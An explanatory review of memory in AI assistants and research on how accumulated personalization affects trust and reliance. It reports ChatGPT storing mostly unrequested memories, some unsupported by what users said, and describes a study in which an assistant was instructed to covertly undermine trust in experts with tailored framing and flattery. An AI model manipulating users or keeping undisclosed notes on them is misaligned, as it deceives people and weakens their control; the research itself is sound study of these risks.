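# How accumulated personalization changes trust in and reliance on AI assistants

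## What do assistants remember, and what do trust and reliance mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) are chat programs that run on large language models, which produce answers by continuing the text they are given. Early versions started every conversation with no information from previous ones. Since 2024 all three companies have added memory, which is stored text about a user or past conversations that the product gives the model in later conversations. As this text builds up over months of use, the answers fit the user more and more closely. Accumulated personalization means this tailoring based on information from earlier use.

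People ask these assistants about their health, money, work and relationships, so it matters whether memory changes how they use the answers. They might defer more to an assistant that knows them, check it less, or grow attached to it. Memory might also change the answers themselves, for instance by pulling them towards what the user already believes. And people can get used to an assistant over time even if it remembers nothing about them. Any of these could explain why a long-standing user has stopped checking the answers, and much of the research is designed to distinguish between them.

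### How a conversation becomes a note

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. An ordinary chat doesn't change them, so the product stores memories outside the model. Suppose a user mentions, while asking for a recipe, that she is vegetarian. During the chat or some time afterwards, the product saves this fact as a line of text attached to her account. A month later, she opens a new chat and asks where to eat in Lisbon. The product adds the saved line to her question and gives both to the same model that everyone else uses, which generates a reply from the combined text.

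Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, describe ChatGPT's memory as text that the system extracts from a user's dialogues and supplies as context for later ones. Products differ in how much of that text they supply. An older version of Claude's memory added a single summary to every new conversation outside a project and rewrote that summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still documents this version for some business customers. Claude's search through past chats brings in only the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). ChatGPT is also selective. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for stored context when that is likely to improve a response and does not search the whole history each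 time.

Memory can change an answer considerably. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about the newest version of the feature, compares two replies to a diver who wants automatic flash exposure for underwater photographs. Without memory, the assistant gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check compatibility. With memory, it names a particular trigger that fits the diver's camera, housing and flash. The post also shows how a note can do harm. A user who once asked for dinner tips in Singapore has since flown home and asks for takeaway food that is still open, but gets a list of all-night places in Singapore. OpenAI picked these examples to advertise the feature, but they show that a note can alter the substance of an answer, for better or worse. Contextualization is the milder case, in which the assistant frames an answer in terms of the user's work, background or interests without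 changing its substance.

### Saved memories, chat history and their neighbours

Several kinds of stored information can shape an answer, and the settings menus give them confusingly similar names. Saved memories are separate entries, each a sentence or so long, which users can read and delete one by one. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. When a product references chat history, it draws on whatever seems relevant in past conversations, and what it derives from them changes as the user has newer chats.

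Custom instructions are text that users write about themselves or about how the assistant should respond. They are a form of profile-based personalization, which uses information someone provides in advance. Experimenters can give an assistant questionnaire answers much more quickly than it can gather a year of notes, but results from the first setup may not hold for the second.

Some assistants can also use information from connected apps. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature, for example, can draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google asks users to opt in and choose which apps to connect. The feature is then on in every new chat unless they turn it off for that chat.

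Fine-tuning means further training that changes the model's parameters, and none of the features above does that. Companies may also train on what people type. OpenAI, for example, may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on. That training goes into a model that serves all users, and it isn't how ChatGPT remembers that a particular user is vegetarian.

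### When the products got memory, and who has it now

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI announced a test of memory in ChatGPT with a small share of its users (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). OpenAI later dated the full launch to April, and free accounts had memory by September. This first version saved notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip in July.

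The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming started compiling notes from the chat history without being asked. Paying users got it first, and free users received a lighter version from 3 June. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) objected to the file ChatGPT now kept on him and said the closest thing to an official announcement he could find was a social media post. In June 2026 OpenAI replaced the system again. Dreaming, which had supplemented the list of saved memories, became the basis of the new system. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that the system also includes a written summary that users can read and correct at any time.

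Anthropic added memory later and offered it to businesses first. Its *Release notes* date search through past chats to 11 August 2025 and memory to 11 September, for Team plans. Enterprise customers got memory a week later, individual subscribers from 23 October, and free users on 2 March 2026. The launch post, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, presented memory as a feature for professional context, with a separate memory for each project to keep one client's details out of another's work. On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with individual entries that Claude writes and updates during the chat. Since 25 August the same memory has also served Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* states that health, religion, politics and similar subjects stay out of memory unless the user asks to include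 them.

Gemini began learning from past chats on 13 August 2025, at first in some countries and with one model (9to5Google, 2025). The setting was on by default (Google, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). 9to5Google (2026) reported in late February 2026 that the feature was rolling out to free users everywhere except Europe. In March, the connected apps became free for all American users (Google, *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop*, 2026).

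On 26 March 2026, Google added a tool for switching to Gemini from a competing assistant. Sanglaji (2026) describes the procedure in *Make the switch*. Gemini provides a prompt, which the user pastes into the old assistant. The old assistant then writes a summary of what it has stored about the user, and the user pastes that summary into Gemini. People can also upload their complete chat history as a ZIP file. The tool demonstrates that memory is text, since users can copy and paste what took months to build up in one company's product into another's.

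Memory is now on by default for most private users. Claude has it on for Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise, where the organisation decides. Gemini's setting is on by default, including in the United Kingdom, which got the feature and the import tool later, as Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's April 2025 notice referred to people who had "already opted out", which implies that memory was on for everyone else. The exceptions are in regulated settings such as ChatGPT for Healthcare, where the improved memory is off by default.

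Assistants have tended to keep notes on users before giving them ways to inspect those notes. Gemini added a readable summary only in November 2026. It sorts what the product has stored into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. According to Google's support page, the summary is available only to paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, got it to work on a free account abroad.

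### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Company pages describe what memory is meant to hold. The best evidence of what it has held in practice comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The study used data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had requested their files under the GDPR, the European data protection law that gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The files record every time ChatGPT called the internal tool that writes memories. It had never called the tool for 15 of the users. The other 65 had 2,050 entries in total, from 1,058 conversations with 22,971 exchanges, or roughly one entry for every eleven exchanges in those conversations.

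The researchers searched the messages that triggered the notes for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget" and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%. They count the other 96% as notes ChatGPT made without being asked. A keyword search will miss requests in unexpected wording, so the true share of unrequested notes is probably a little lower, but it would take a great many missed requests to change the overall result. The finding fits poorly with OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

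The researchers estimated that 28% of entries held personal data as the GDPR defines it, and that 7% fell into its specially protected categories, most often health. Among participants, 91% had some personal data in memory and 35% had something about their health, although OpenAI's documentation said that the system was trained not to store sensitive information unprompted. These figures are uncertain because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and when two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 by hand, they agreed with the model only 74% of the time.

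The model also labeled 52% of entries as having psychological content, and here its labels matched the human ones much better, at 93%. The category is broad, though. It includes fears and loneliness, but nearly three quarters of it consists of "desires", which include ordinary preferences and goals, such as wanting to learn Spanish. One entry that the researchers reproduce records that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short.

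Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes the system's own earlier memories. The overlap with the triggering message alone is 47%. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. Others point to a habit of reading too much into what users say. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, a reasonable guess that looks just like something the user said once it is stored.

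All of these entries come from the older system, which wrote its notes during a chat. The newer system compiles its summary in the background and depends even less on requests, so the share of memories that nobody asked for has probably grown.

### What users think is kept

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly university-educated, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some believed it lasted only for one conversation. Others thought it was a kind of training, in which their chats became part of the model and might be revealed to strangers. A third group, often people with some technical background, were closer to the truth and said the system summarised what they typed or extracted points from it. Many did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. Eighteen interviews are too few to estimate how common each belief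 is, but intelligent, regular users held all of them.

The first belief has practical consequences. The researchers found people opening a new chat to "reset" an assistant that had got stuck on a bad instruction. That made sense when every chat began blank, but with memory on, the new chat may carry over the same instruction. Someone who asks a question again in a new chat may also mistake the answer for an independent second opinion, even though the same notes shaped both answers.

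### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most research on whether people depend too much on machines takes its vocabulary from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. By this definition, people don't need to trust a calculator with a sum they can do in their head, or a film recommendation when they wouldn't mind watching a bad film.

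Reliance means acting on what the assistant says. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without determining it. For example, a clerk with forty files to finish by noon may accept every suggestion from a system she distrusts. A lawyer may trust an assistant and still read each contract herself because she is responsible for it. So a study that finds memory raises trust has not shown that people would act differently.

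Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, such as the twelve-statement scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, on which people rate how far they agree that a system is dependable or deceptive. They measure reliance through behaviour, most simply by how often a person's final decision agrees with the assistant's advice. But a person who already knows the answer will agree with a correct assistant without relying on it. Many experiments therefore ask participants for a decision both before and after they see the advice. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used this design to compute a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves towards the advice. Somebody who first estimates 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has moved half of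 the way, so the "weight of advice" is 0.5.

Researchers can't tell from these measures whether following the advice was a good idea. To judge that, they need to know the right answers, and they usually have the assistant give some wrong ones. Overreliance is then the share of wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right answers that they reject. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant when it is right and not when it is wrong, which is hard because users seldom know in advance which is which. One way to find out is verification, which means checking an answer against a source other than the assistant. Researchers record verification separately, for example by counting the sources people open, because a person may check an answer and then follow it.

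### One hundred cases

Suppose an assistant is right in 80 out of 100 cases, and we observe one user early on and again after some months.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Reliance: all answers followed, of 100 | 68 | 86 |
| Underreliance: share of right answers rejected | 25% | 10% |
| Overreliance: share of wrong answers accepted | 40% | 70% |

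Reliance has risen by 18 cases. If the user's first judgement matched the assistant's in 50 cases on both occasions, and she never moved away from a shared answer, the switch fraction has doubled from 36% (18 of the 50 disagreements) to 72% (36 of 50). A study that reported only these numbers could describe the change as growing confidence in a useful tool or as growing gullibility. Both descriptions would be partly right, because the user now rejects far less good advice but also follows far more bad advice.

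She became less discriminating. At first she followed 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. Later she followed 90% and 70%, a gap of only 20 points. If she had instead reached the same total of 86 by following all 80 right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, both kinds of error would have fallen.

Whether she is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If each case is a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong answer means getting the case right, her score rises from 72 correct to 78, though following the assistant blindly would have earned her 80. She accepts 12 more right answers, but also 6 more wrong ones that she could have caught. She is better off if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, but worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be the case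 with a drug dose or a legal deadline.

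## Why might being remembered raise or lower trust?

In the example of one hundred cases, the user followed more of the assistant's answers, both good and bad, after some months. Memory or habit could have caused this. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways being remembered might raise trust, and about as many ways it might lower it. Most of these ideas are older than today's assistants. Their predictions differ, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

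### Reasons to expect more trust

One explanation comes from research on friendship. In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by gradually telling each other more about themselves. They share more broadly (more topics, in more detail) and more deeply (more intimate matters), and each disclosure brings them closer, which makes the next one easier. An assistant without memory interrupts this loop because the user has to introduce herself again in every chat. If the theory carries over to machines, closeness and disclosure should increase faster from session to session when the assistant has memory.

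An assistant has no private life to reveal, so it can't confide in people the way friends confide in each other, but people may respond to an imitation. Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, describe a 1998 experiment by Moon in which a computer made increasingly personal statements about itself. People rated it more attractive, told it more intimate things and became more likely to buy a product from it.

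Familiarity might also raise trust without any exchange of confidences. According to research that Bickmore and Picard review, the most reliable signs that two speakers know each other are references to shared knowledge and to a common past or future. An assistant that starts a chat by asking how the user's house move went gives the same sign. This may reduce psychological distance (how remote the assistant feels) and make the user more comfortable with its advice. If so, trust should rise even when the remembered fact is irrelevant to the user's question.

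According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, people can respond to a message by weighing its arguments (the central route) or by relying on cues such as how likeable the source seems (the peripheral route). They mostly take the central route when the decision matters to them and they are able to think it through. If being remembered is a peripheral cue, it should influence the choice of a film more than the choice of a mortgage. But memory can also supply arguments. A mortgage recommendation that accounts for the user's irregular income gives her an argument to weigh, and its effect should depend on how good that argument is. Even a persuasive argument may not raise her trust. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that arguments tailored to people's circumstances influenced their decisions without raising their trust ratings.

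The simplest explanation is that the advice gets better. The diver whose assistant names a flash trigger that fits her camera has a new reason to trust it. *GROW* (2026), a study of an AI coach for students, reports that when students lost trust in the coach, they complained about poor follow-through and vague advice, not that it seemed uncaring. They took continuity between conversations as a stronger sign of reliability than expressive language. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites research in which users of mental health chatbots named generic answers and the lack of memory between sessions as main shortcomings.

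Greater trust is warranted when remembering the user improves an assistant's advice, but it should rise only on questions where the stored facts help, so that the user follows more right answers without following more wrong ones. The danger is that trust also rises on other questions. Someone who has had excellent restaurant tips from an assistant that knows her tastes may also believe what it tells her about a change in tax law, although knowing her tastes doesn't make it more accurate on that subject.

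### Reasons to expect less

Reactance is the urge to resist when we feel that someone is limiting our freedom to choose. A stranger who claims to know just what you need can provoke it, and perhaps an assistant can too. The effect should be strongest early on and fade with acquaintance. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reactance may explain why, on the first day of a five-day trial, people with personalized assistants reported taking less advice than people with an ordinary one. This explanation fits poorly for the group whose assistant had memory, because on the first day it had nothing to remember. The researchers note that the personalized models also had different instructions, which may have caused the difference instead.

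Memory could reduce reactance. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing AI Conversational Agents for Effective Advice-Giving*, Hashemi (2025) found that chatbot advice provoked less reactance when it matched a user's earlier preferences, and that people were then more inclined to follow it. An assistant with a record of those preferences can match them more easily, whether or not those preferences are wise.

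Privacy is a more obvious worry. People like the benefits of personalization but dislike handing over the data it requires, which researchers call the personalization–privacy paradox. If privacy concern drives distrust, distrust should depend on how visible the memory is and how sensitive the subject is, and users should disclose less. In *Memory in the Chatbot*, Xing, Peng and colleagues (2024) combine this with the friendship account in a single model, in which memory increases closeness, which encourages disclosure, but also increases privacy concern, which discourages it. They expect that telling users clearly what happens to their information will change the second effect. They proposed an experiment and reported no results, but their model shows how an average can hide opposite reactions. If half the users trust an assistant more because it remembers them and the other half trust it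 less, average trust may not change.

Users may also wonder what the memory is for. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians who used Snapchat's chatbot My AI for four weeks. One participant thought it was posing as a friend to figure her out, and took its adverts as proof that its purpose was to make money. Nearly everyone was unsure what data it collected, and many limited what they told it. Over the month, some found it more natural to use and others grew more critical. The study had no comparison group, so it can show that such suspicion exists but not whether memory makes it worse. If memory does, the same remembered fact should harm trust more when it comes with a sales pitch.

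Finally, an assistant with memory can get the user's life wrong. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on mental health support, notes that accumulated context creates new opportunities to misread people's needs or respond in ways that don't fit their circumstances. This happened to the user who asked for a late dinner and got a list of places in Singapore. Such errors are unusually easy to spot, because a patient knows which city she lives in even if she can't tell whether a dose is correct. Trust should therefore drop suddenly after one. The drop may be useful if it reminds her to check the dose as well, but it could also put her off good advice.

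### What the earlier experiments varied

Researchers tested some of these ideas long before chatbots ran on language models, though often without varying memory itself. In *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, Komiak and Benbasat (2006) studied recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. They distinguished cognitive trust, a reasoned belief that the agent is competent and honest, from emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on it. People who saw the agent as more personalized had more of both kinds of trust and a stronger intention to use it.

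Cognitive trust influenced people's intention to use the agent as a decision aid both directly and through emotional trust. It influenced their intention to let the agent decide for them only through emotional trust. A good opinion of the agent's competence therefore made people willing to hand over the decision only as far as it made them feel comfortable. However, the study measured intentions, and it defined personalization as how well the agent seemed to represent a shopper's needs, so it provides little evidence about the effects of memory as opposed to tailoring.

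Komiak and Benbasat treated familiarity as a separate cause and found that it raised both kinds of trust. In her 2003 thesis, *The impact of internalization and familiarity on trust and adoption*, Komiak studied a closely related model and reported that familiarity had a small total effect on the intention to use an agent, which suggests that shoppers decide mainly at first use. She also recorded 49 people thinking aloud, for 40 minutes each on average, and counted the mental steps by which they formed trust or distrust. The count fell by almost half from the first interaction to the second and then levelled off. So people may soon stop deliberating about an agent they have used before, even if it has not become more personal.

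In a 2005 article, Bickmore and Picard describe Laura, an animated exercise adviser they built to form a relationship with its users. People talked to Laura on their home computers for about ten minutes a day over a month, choosing their replies from menus. The researchers randomly assigned 101 people to a friendly Laura, a businesslike Laura or no adviser. At the end, people with the friendly version liked her more than those with the businesslike version did, rating her 5.21 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale. Given a choice of goodbyes, 69% of the friendly group told Laura they would miss her, compared with 35% of the businesslike group.

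The result for trust is weaker. It comes from a "bond" score that combines trust with liking. On day 27, the friendly Laura scored 4.64 and the businesslike one 4.33. Bickmore and Picard give a one-tailed p-value of 0.01 for this difference, but an ordinary t-test on the printed means and standard deviations, with about 30 people in each group, gives roughly 0.11. The published figure presumably relies on some adjustment. The two groups with an adviser exercised equally, so people became fonder of the friendly Laura without doing more of what she recommended.

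The friendly version of Laura could refer back to earlier conversations and talk about the time spent apart. But it also made small talk, joked, sympathised, chatted about the relationship, used more familiar language and appeared to move closer on the screen. The businesslike version did little or none of this. Because the two versions differed in so many ways, we can't tell what memory contributed. Daily contact didn't always help either, as most of the people interviewed found Laura repetitive at some point, and a few said this reduced their motivation to exercise.

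*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) came much closer to varying memory alone. In the study, 169 people talked to a chatbot about flossing their teeth once a week for three weeks. For one group, the chatbot mentioned earlier sessions only in general terms. For the other two, it quoted or paraphrased what the person had said the week before. Both of these groups rated the chatbot as more engaged than the first group did, and as more intelligent (p = 0.009 for paraphrases and 0.030 for exact quotation). They were no more eager to keep using it, and they didn't give longer answers. Exact quotation also made people worry more that the chatbot was collecting too much about them (p = 0.023), although average privacy concern was below the neutral midpoint in every group. The questionnaire had eleven such items, so one or two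 of the weaker results could be due to chance.

Interviews with fifteen participants help explain the mixed ratings. Some were startled to see their own words again, and some called exact quotation "creepy". But when they compared all three versions, all fifteen ranked the general references last. Ten preferred paraphrase and five preferred quotation. One person who had received only general references had kept her sentences simple because she doubted that the chatbot could follow anything harder, so an assistant that seems to forget can discourage disclosure too. Cox and colleagues didn't measure trust itself. They also tested something narrower than memory, because the chatbot collected everyone's answers and the versions differed only in whether it showed that it had kept them.

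In a medical study, however, an AI doctor that remembered its patients came across as intrusive, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Paging Doctor Robot?*. The study, *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?* (2021), gave roughly 300 patients (Advisory Board, 2021) two online Covid-19 risk assessment sessions, ten days apart. The chatbot introduced itself as an AI, a human doctor or a human doctor with AI assistance. At the second session, it either used the patient's first name and recalled the previous conversation, or asked for the name and medical history again. The comparison with human doctors is shaky because about 78% of the people who were supposed to have a human doctor thought they were talking to an AI.

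A follow-up, *When an AI Doctor Gets Personal*, distinguished between remembering a patient's medical history and remembering their social life. Penn State reports that patients were more satisfied with an AI doctor that recalled social information, but only if they had control over their privacy. This fits the privacy explanation better than reactance to familiarity itself, since talking about a patient's personal life is more familiar than listing their symptoms.

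### Memory and months of use arrive together

By the time an assistant has a long record of an ordinary user, that person has also practised with it, seen it succeed and decided to keep using it. Each of these can raise trust even without memory.

Even in careful records of use, it is hard to separate the effects of an assistant's memory from those of the user's practice. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent with memory for two weeks. Their opening accounts got about 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter over the two weeks, while their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They may have learned what to tell the agent, or they may have had less to explain because of its memory.

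Average trust in an assistant can rise even if nobody's trust changes, because users who trust it less may be more likely to leave. Imagine 1,000 new users, half of whom rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and half at 4, for an average of 5. After six months, 400 of the first group remain but only 200 of the second. The average among those who remain is now 5.33, and the assistant has six months of notes on each of them, so its memory could appear to have raised their trust. The same problem affects research on trust between people. Bickmore and Picard cite surveys of 1,200 customers in which those who expected to see the same service provider again reported more trust than those who didn't. Familiarity may build trust in a hairdresser, for example, but customers who distrust their hairdresser also go elsewhere.

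Trust can also affect how much an assistant remembers. Users who already trust it tell it more, and users who distrust it can turn memory off. A survey could therefore find more trust among people with more stored memories even if memory had no effect on trust. Accounting for how long people have used the product helps only a little, because two people who have both used it for six months may have differed in trust from the first week and shared different amounts as a result.

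To isolate the effect of memory, researchers need to randomly assign people to an assistant with or without it, and keep the model, topics and number of sessions the same. Suppose trust starts at 4.0 in both groups and after five sessions reaches 4.8 with memory and 4.7 without. Repeated exposure then accounts for 0.7 of the memory group's 0.8-point gain, and memory for the remaining 0.1. Researchers who studied only the memory group could easily credit memory with the whole gain. Akbulut and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that participants grew closer to the assistant at much the same rate with or without memory.

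Even this design measures the combined effect of everything memory does. Better advice and the feeling of being known would both count towards the 0.1, but only better advice would justify the extra trust. Separating the two effects requires another group whose assistant uses its notes to improve the advice but never mentions them.

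## Do people defer more to an assistant that knows them?

Experiments so far give only weak evidence that people follow an assistant's advice more because it knows them. In some, giving the assistant information about its user made people follow its advice slightly more often, while in others it made no measurable difference or made the assistant less persuasive. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the information changes the advice itself or only how the assistant presents it.

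Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to the design that isolates memory. In a trial published in September 2026, they randomly gave each participant one of three chatbots. The control group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of the user's earlier sessions, which the researchers updated at the end of each day. The survey group's chatbot had a profile of the user from the start. Gemini wrote this profile from a questionnaire on personality, politics, values, hobbies and recent life events, which took about 26 minutes.

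Each day for five days, participants talked to their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic in their relationships, such as personal boundaries or how to start a difficult conversation. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and dropout rates were similar across the three groups. The analysis covers 992 participants.

The researchers told both personalized chatbots to work personal details into their suggestions without announcing them, and never to mention that they had a summary or a profile. The personalization was therefore less obvious than when an assistant begins with "since you're vegetarian", but participants still noticed it. On a seven-point scale of how personalized the chatbot seemed, the memory group's rating was 0.80 points higher than the control group's, and the survey group's was 0.94 points higher.

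### Ten impossible uses for a paperclip

After the last conversation, everyone had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. Participants were told they would earn 10 cents for each physically possible use, plus $2 if every use on their list was possible. (Everyone later received the full $4.) People who got stuck could open a box of 20 suggestions from "the assistant". Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or changing a SIM card. The other ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal.

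Everyone saw the same suggestions, which the researchers had prepared in advance, so the assistant's memory couldn't improve them. The test measures whether the trust people build in conversations about their relationships carries over to a subject where knowing them doesn't help.

On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and the survey group accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread between people, was 0.05 for the memory group and 0.07 for the survey group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

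The memory group also accepted, on average, 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). The survey group accepted 0.28 more, which could easily be chance. If memory makes people accept more good suggestions and no more bad ones, it improves their reliance, as with the user in the hundred-case example who follows all 80 right answers and only 6 wrong ones.

There are two reasons to doubt the result for plausible suggestions. The researchers had planned to count only the impossible ones, so this result is exploratory. They also made more than twenty exploratory comparisons between groups and did not correct the result for that number. In twenty independent comparisons with no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value this low is about 42%.

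Second, they report no test of whether memory increased acceptance of plausible suggestions more than impossible ones, as it would if it improved people's judgement. The increases of 0.48 and 0.12 might both reflect one small rise in people's willingness to accept anything from the box. That would be a mild form of the deference that critics of memory worry about.

The test was also imperfect. Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable, since a magnetised steel paperclip does work as a compass needle. Some participants may not have thought of the box as the chatbot they had been talking to all week, and so would have had little reason to extend their trust to it.

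### What the trial can and can't rule out

Before the trial, the researchers set a d of 0.30 as the smallest effect they wanted to detect. They calculated that 380 people per group would give them at least a 90% chance of detecting it, but they ended up with about 330. On the paperclip test, a d of 0.30 is a difference of roughly 0.7 impossible suggestions per person. If memory had an effect that large, the trial would very probably have detected it.

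The study could easily have missed a smaller effect. With 330 people per group, a true effect of d = 0.10 would produce a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it with 90% probability would take about 2,100 people per group.

The 95% confidence interval for memory's effect, which gives a more precise answer than the planning figure, runs from about 0.27 fewer impossible suggestions accepted out of ten to 0.51 more (d = −0.11 to 0.21). So five days of memory probably didn't make people accept even one more bad suggestion out of ten, on average, but it could have made them accept half a suggestion more. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in one person but could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

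Five days is also short compared with the months over which an ordinary assistant collects notes. A four-week UK trial by Kirk and colleagues varied memory too, but it was mainly about attachment and well-being.

Akbulut and colleagues report no difference in people's regret about sharing information or in how creepy the chatbot seemed. In one figure caption, though, they overstate these results, writing that survey-based personalization may increase regret (p = 0.288 after correction for multiple tests) and that memory reduces creepiness (p = 0.150, uncorrected).

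### Would they act on the advice?

After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. On the first day, ratings were 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey-profile group than in the control group. The chatbots' instructions may explain these lower ratings. Both personalized chatbots were instructed to make very few of their responses generic and to match the user's tone, and on the first day the memory chatbot had to do this without any information about the user.

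The instructions stayed the same all week while the memory grew, so if memory made people more willing to act on advice, the memory group's ratings should have risen faster than the control group's. Ratings rose by about 0.10 points per session in the memory group and 0.08 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). Over the four sessions after the first, the difference adds up to 0.08 points, give or take 0.2.

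The survey group's ratings rose faster than the control group's (p = 0.046), although its chatbot's profile never changed. On the fitted trend lines, both personalized groups were still below the control group on the last day, the survey group by roughly 0.2 points and the memory group by roughly 0.25. The gap had narrowed considerably by then, as Akbulut and colleagues write, but mainly for the survey group.

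Opinions of the chatbot improved in every group. Ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session, and closeness rose by 0.15, with no reliable differences between the groups. People rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures showing increasing overlap between two circles, "self" and "AI". Average closeness was 4.22 with the survey profile, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. Repeated exposure most likely caused the rise, but the topic also changed every day, so some of the rise may have come from more useful topics later in the week.

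Memory may have made people talk more about themselves. The number of personal statements in their messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group (p = 0.011), mostly because people shared more opinions and experiences. They didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate, although under social penetration theory disclosure and closeness should rise together. This result is exploratory too, and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) was not quite significant after correction.

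### Turning away from other people

People can also defer to an assistant by no longer asking anyone else. Before and after the trial, participants rated how comfortable they would feel asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice on personal issues. Over the five days, comfort with all three kinds of human adviser fell in the control and memory groups, while comfort with friends and experts held steady in the survey group.

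After adjustment for initial ratings, the control group ended up 0.66 points less comfortable with an expert than with the chatbot. This gap was 0.30 points narrower in the survey group, a significant difference (q = 0.030, where q is a corrected p-value). The gap between a friend and the chatbot was also 0.25 points narrower in the survey group, but this difference was not quite significant (q = 0.073).

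Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using a large file of personal data feels like a machine, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a human confidant and so competes with real ones. But people in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing, also became less comfortable with human advisers, which is a problem for this explanation. The trial also can't show that chatbots caused the loss, because every participant talked to one. Five days of thinking about old hurts and difficult conversations might have made participants warier of asking a friend.

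Memory didn't make people more approving of AI advice in general, either. Approval of seeking advice from chatbots rose slightly across the three groups combined, but the memory group's final approval was 0.22 points lower than the control group's (p = 0.003), after adjusting for initial approval. This comparison was also exploratory, and the difference in instructions could have caused the result. Still, we would expect the opposite if memory made people defer.

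### An assistant that argues with the experts

In the DeepMind trial, personal information could change both what the chatbot advised and how it presented that advice. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, varied only the presentation. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine Harborview, a fictional city with a flooding problem. In the scenario, experts have assessed a new system of automatic flood barriers and recommend setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and how confident they were in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

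Participants then questioned an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It was instructed to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, without openly disagreeing with them or recommending a decision. Everyone got the same counterarguments, which the researchers had written in advance. For half of the participants, the assistant contextualized these by saying it would explain the matter based on their background, such as nursing, and using analogies from that field. Within each group, it was also warm to half of the participants, praising their questions and adding emojis. Afterwards, participants answered the two questions again.

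| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
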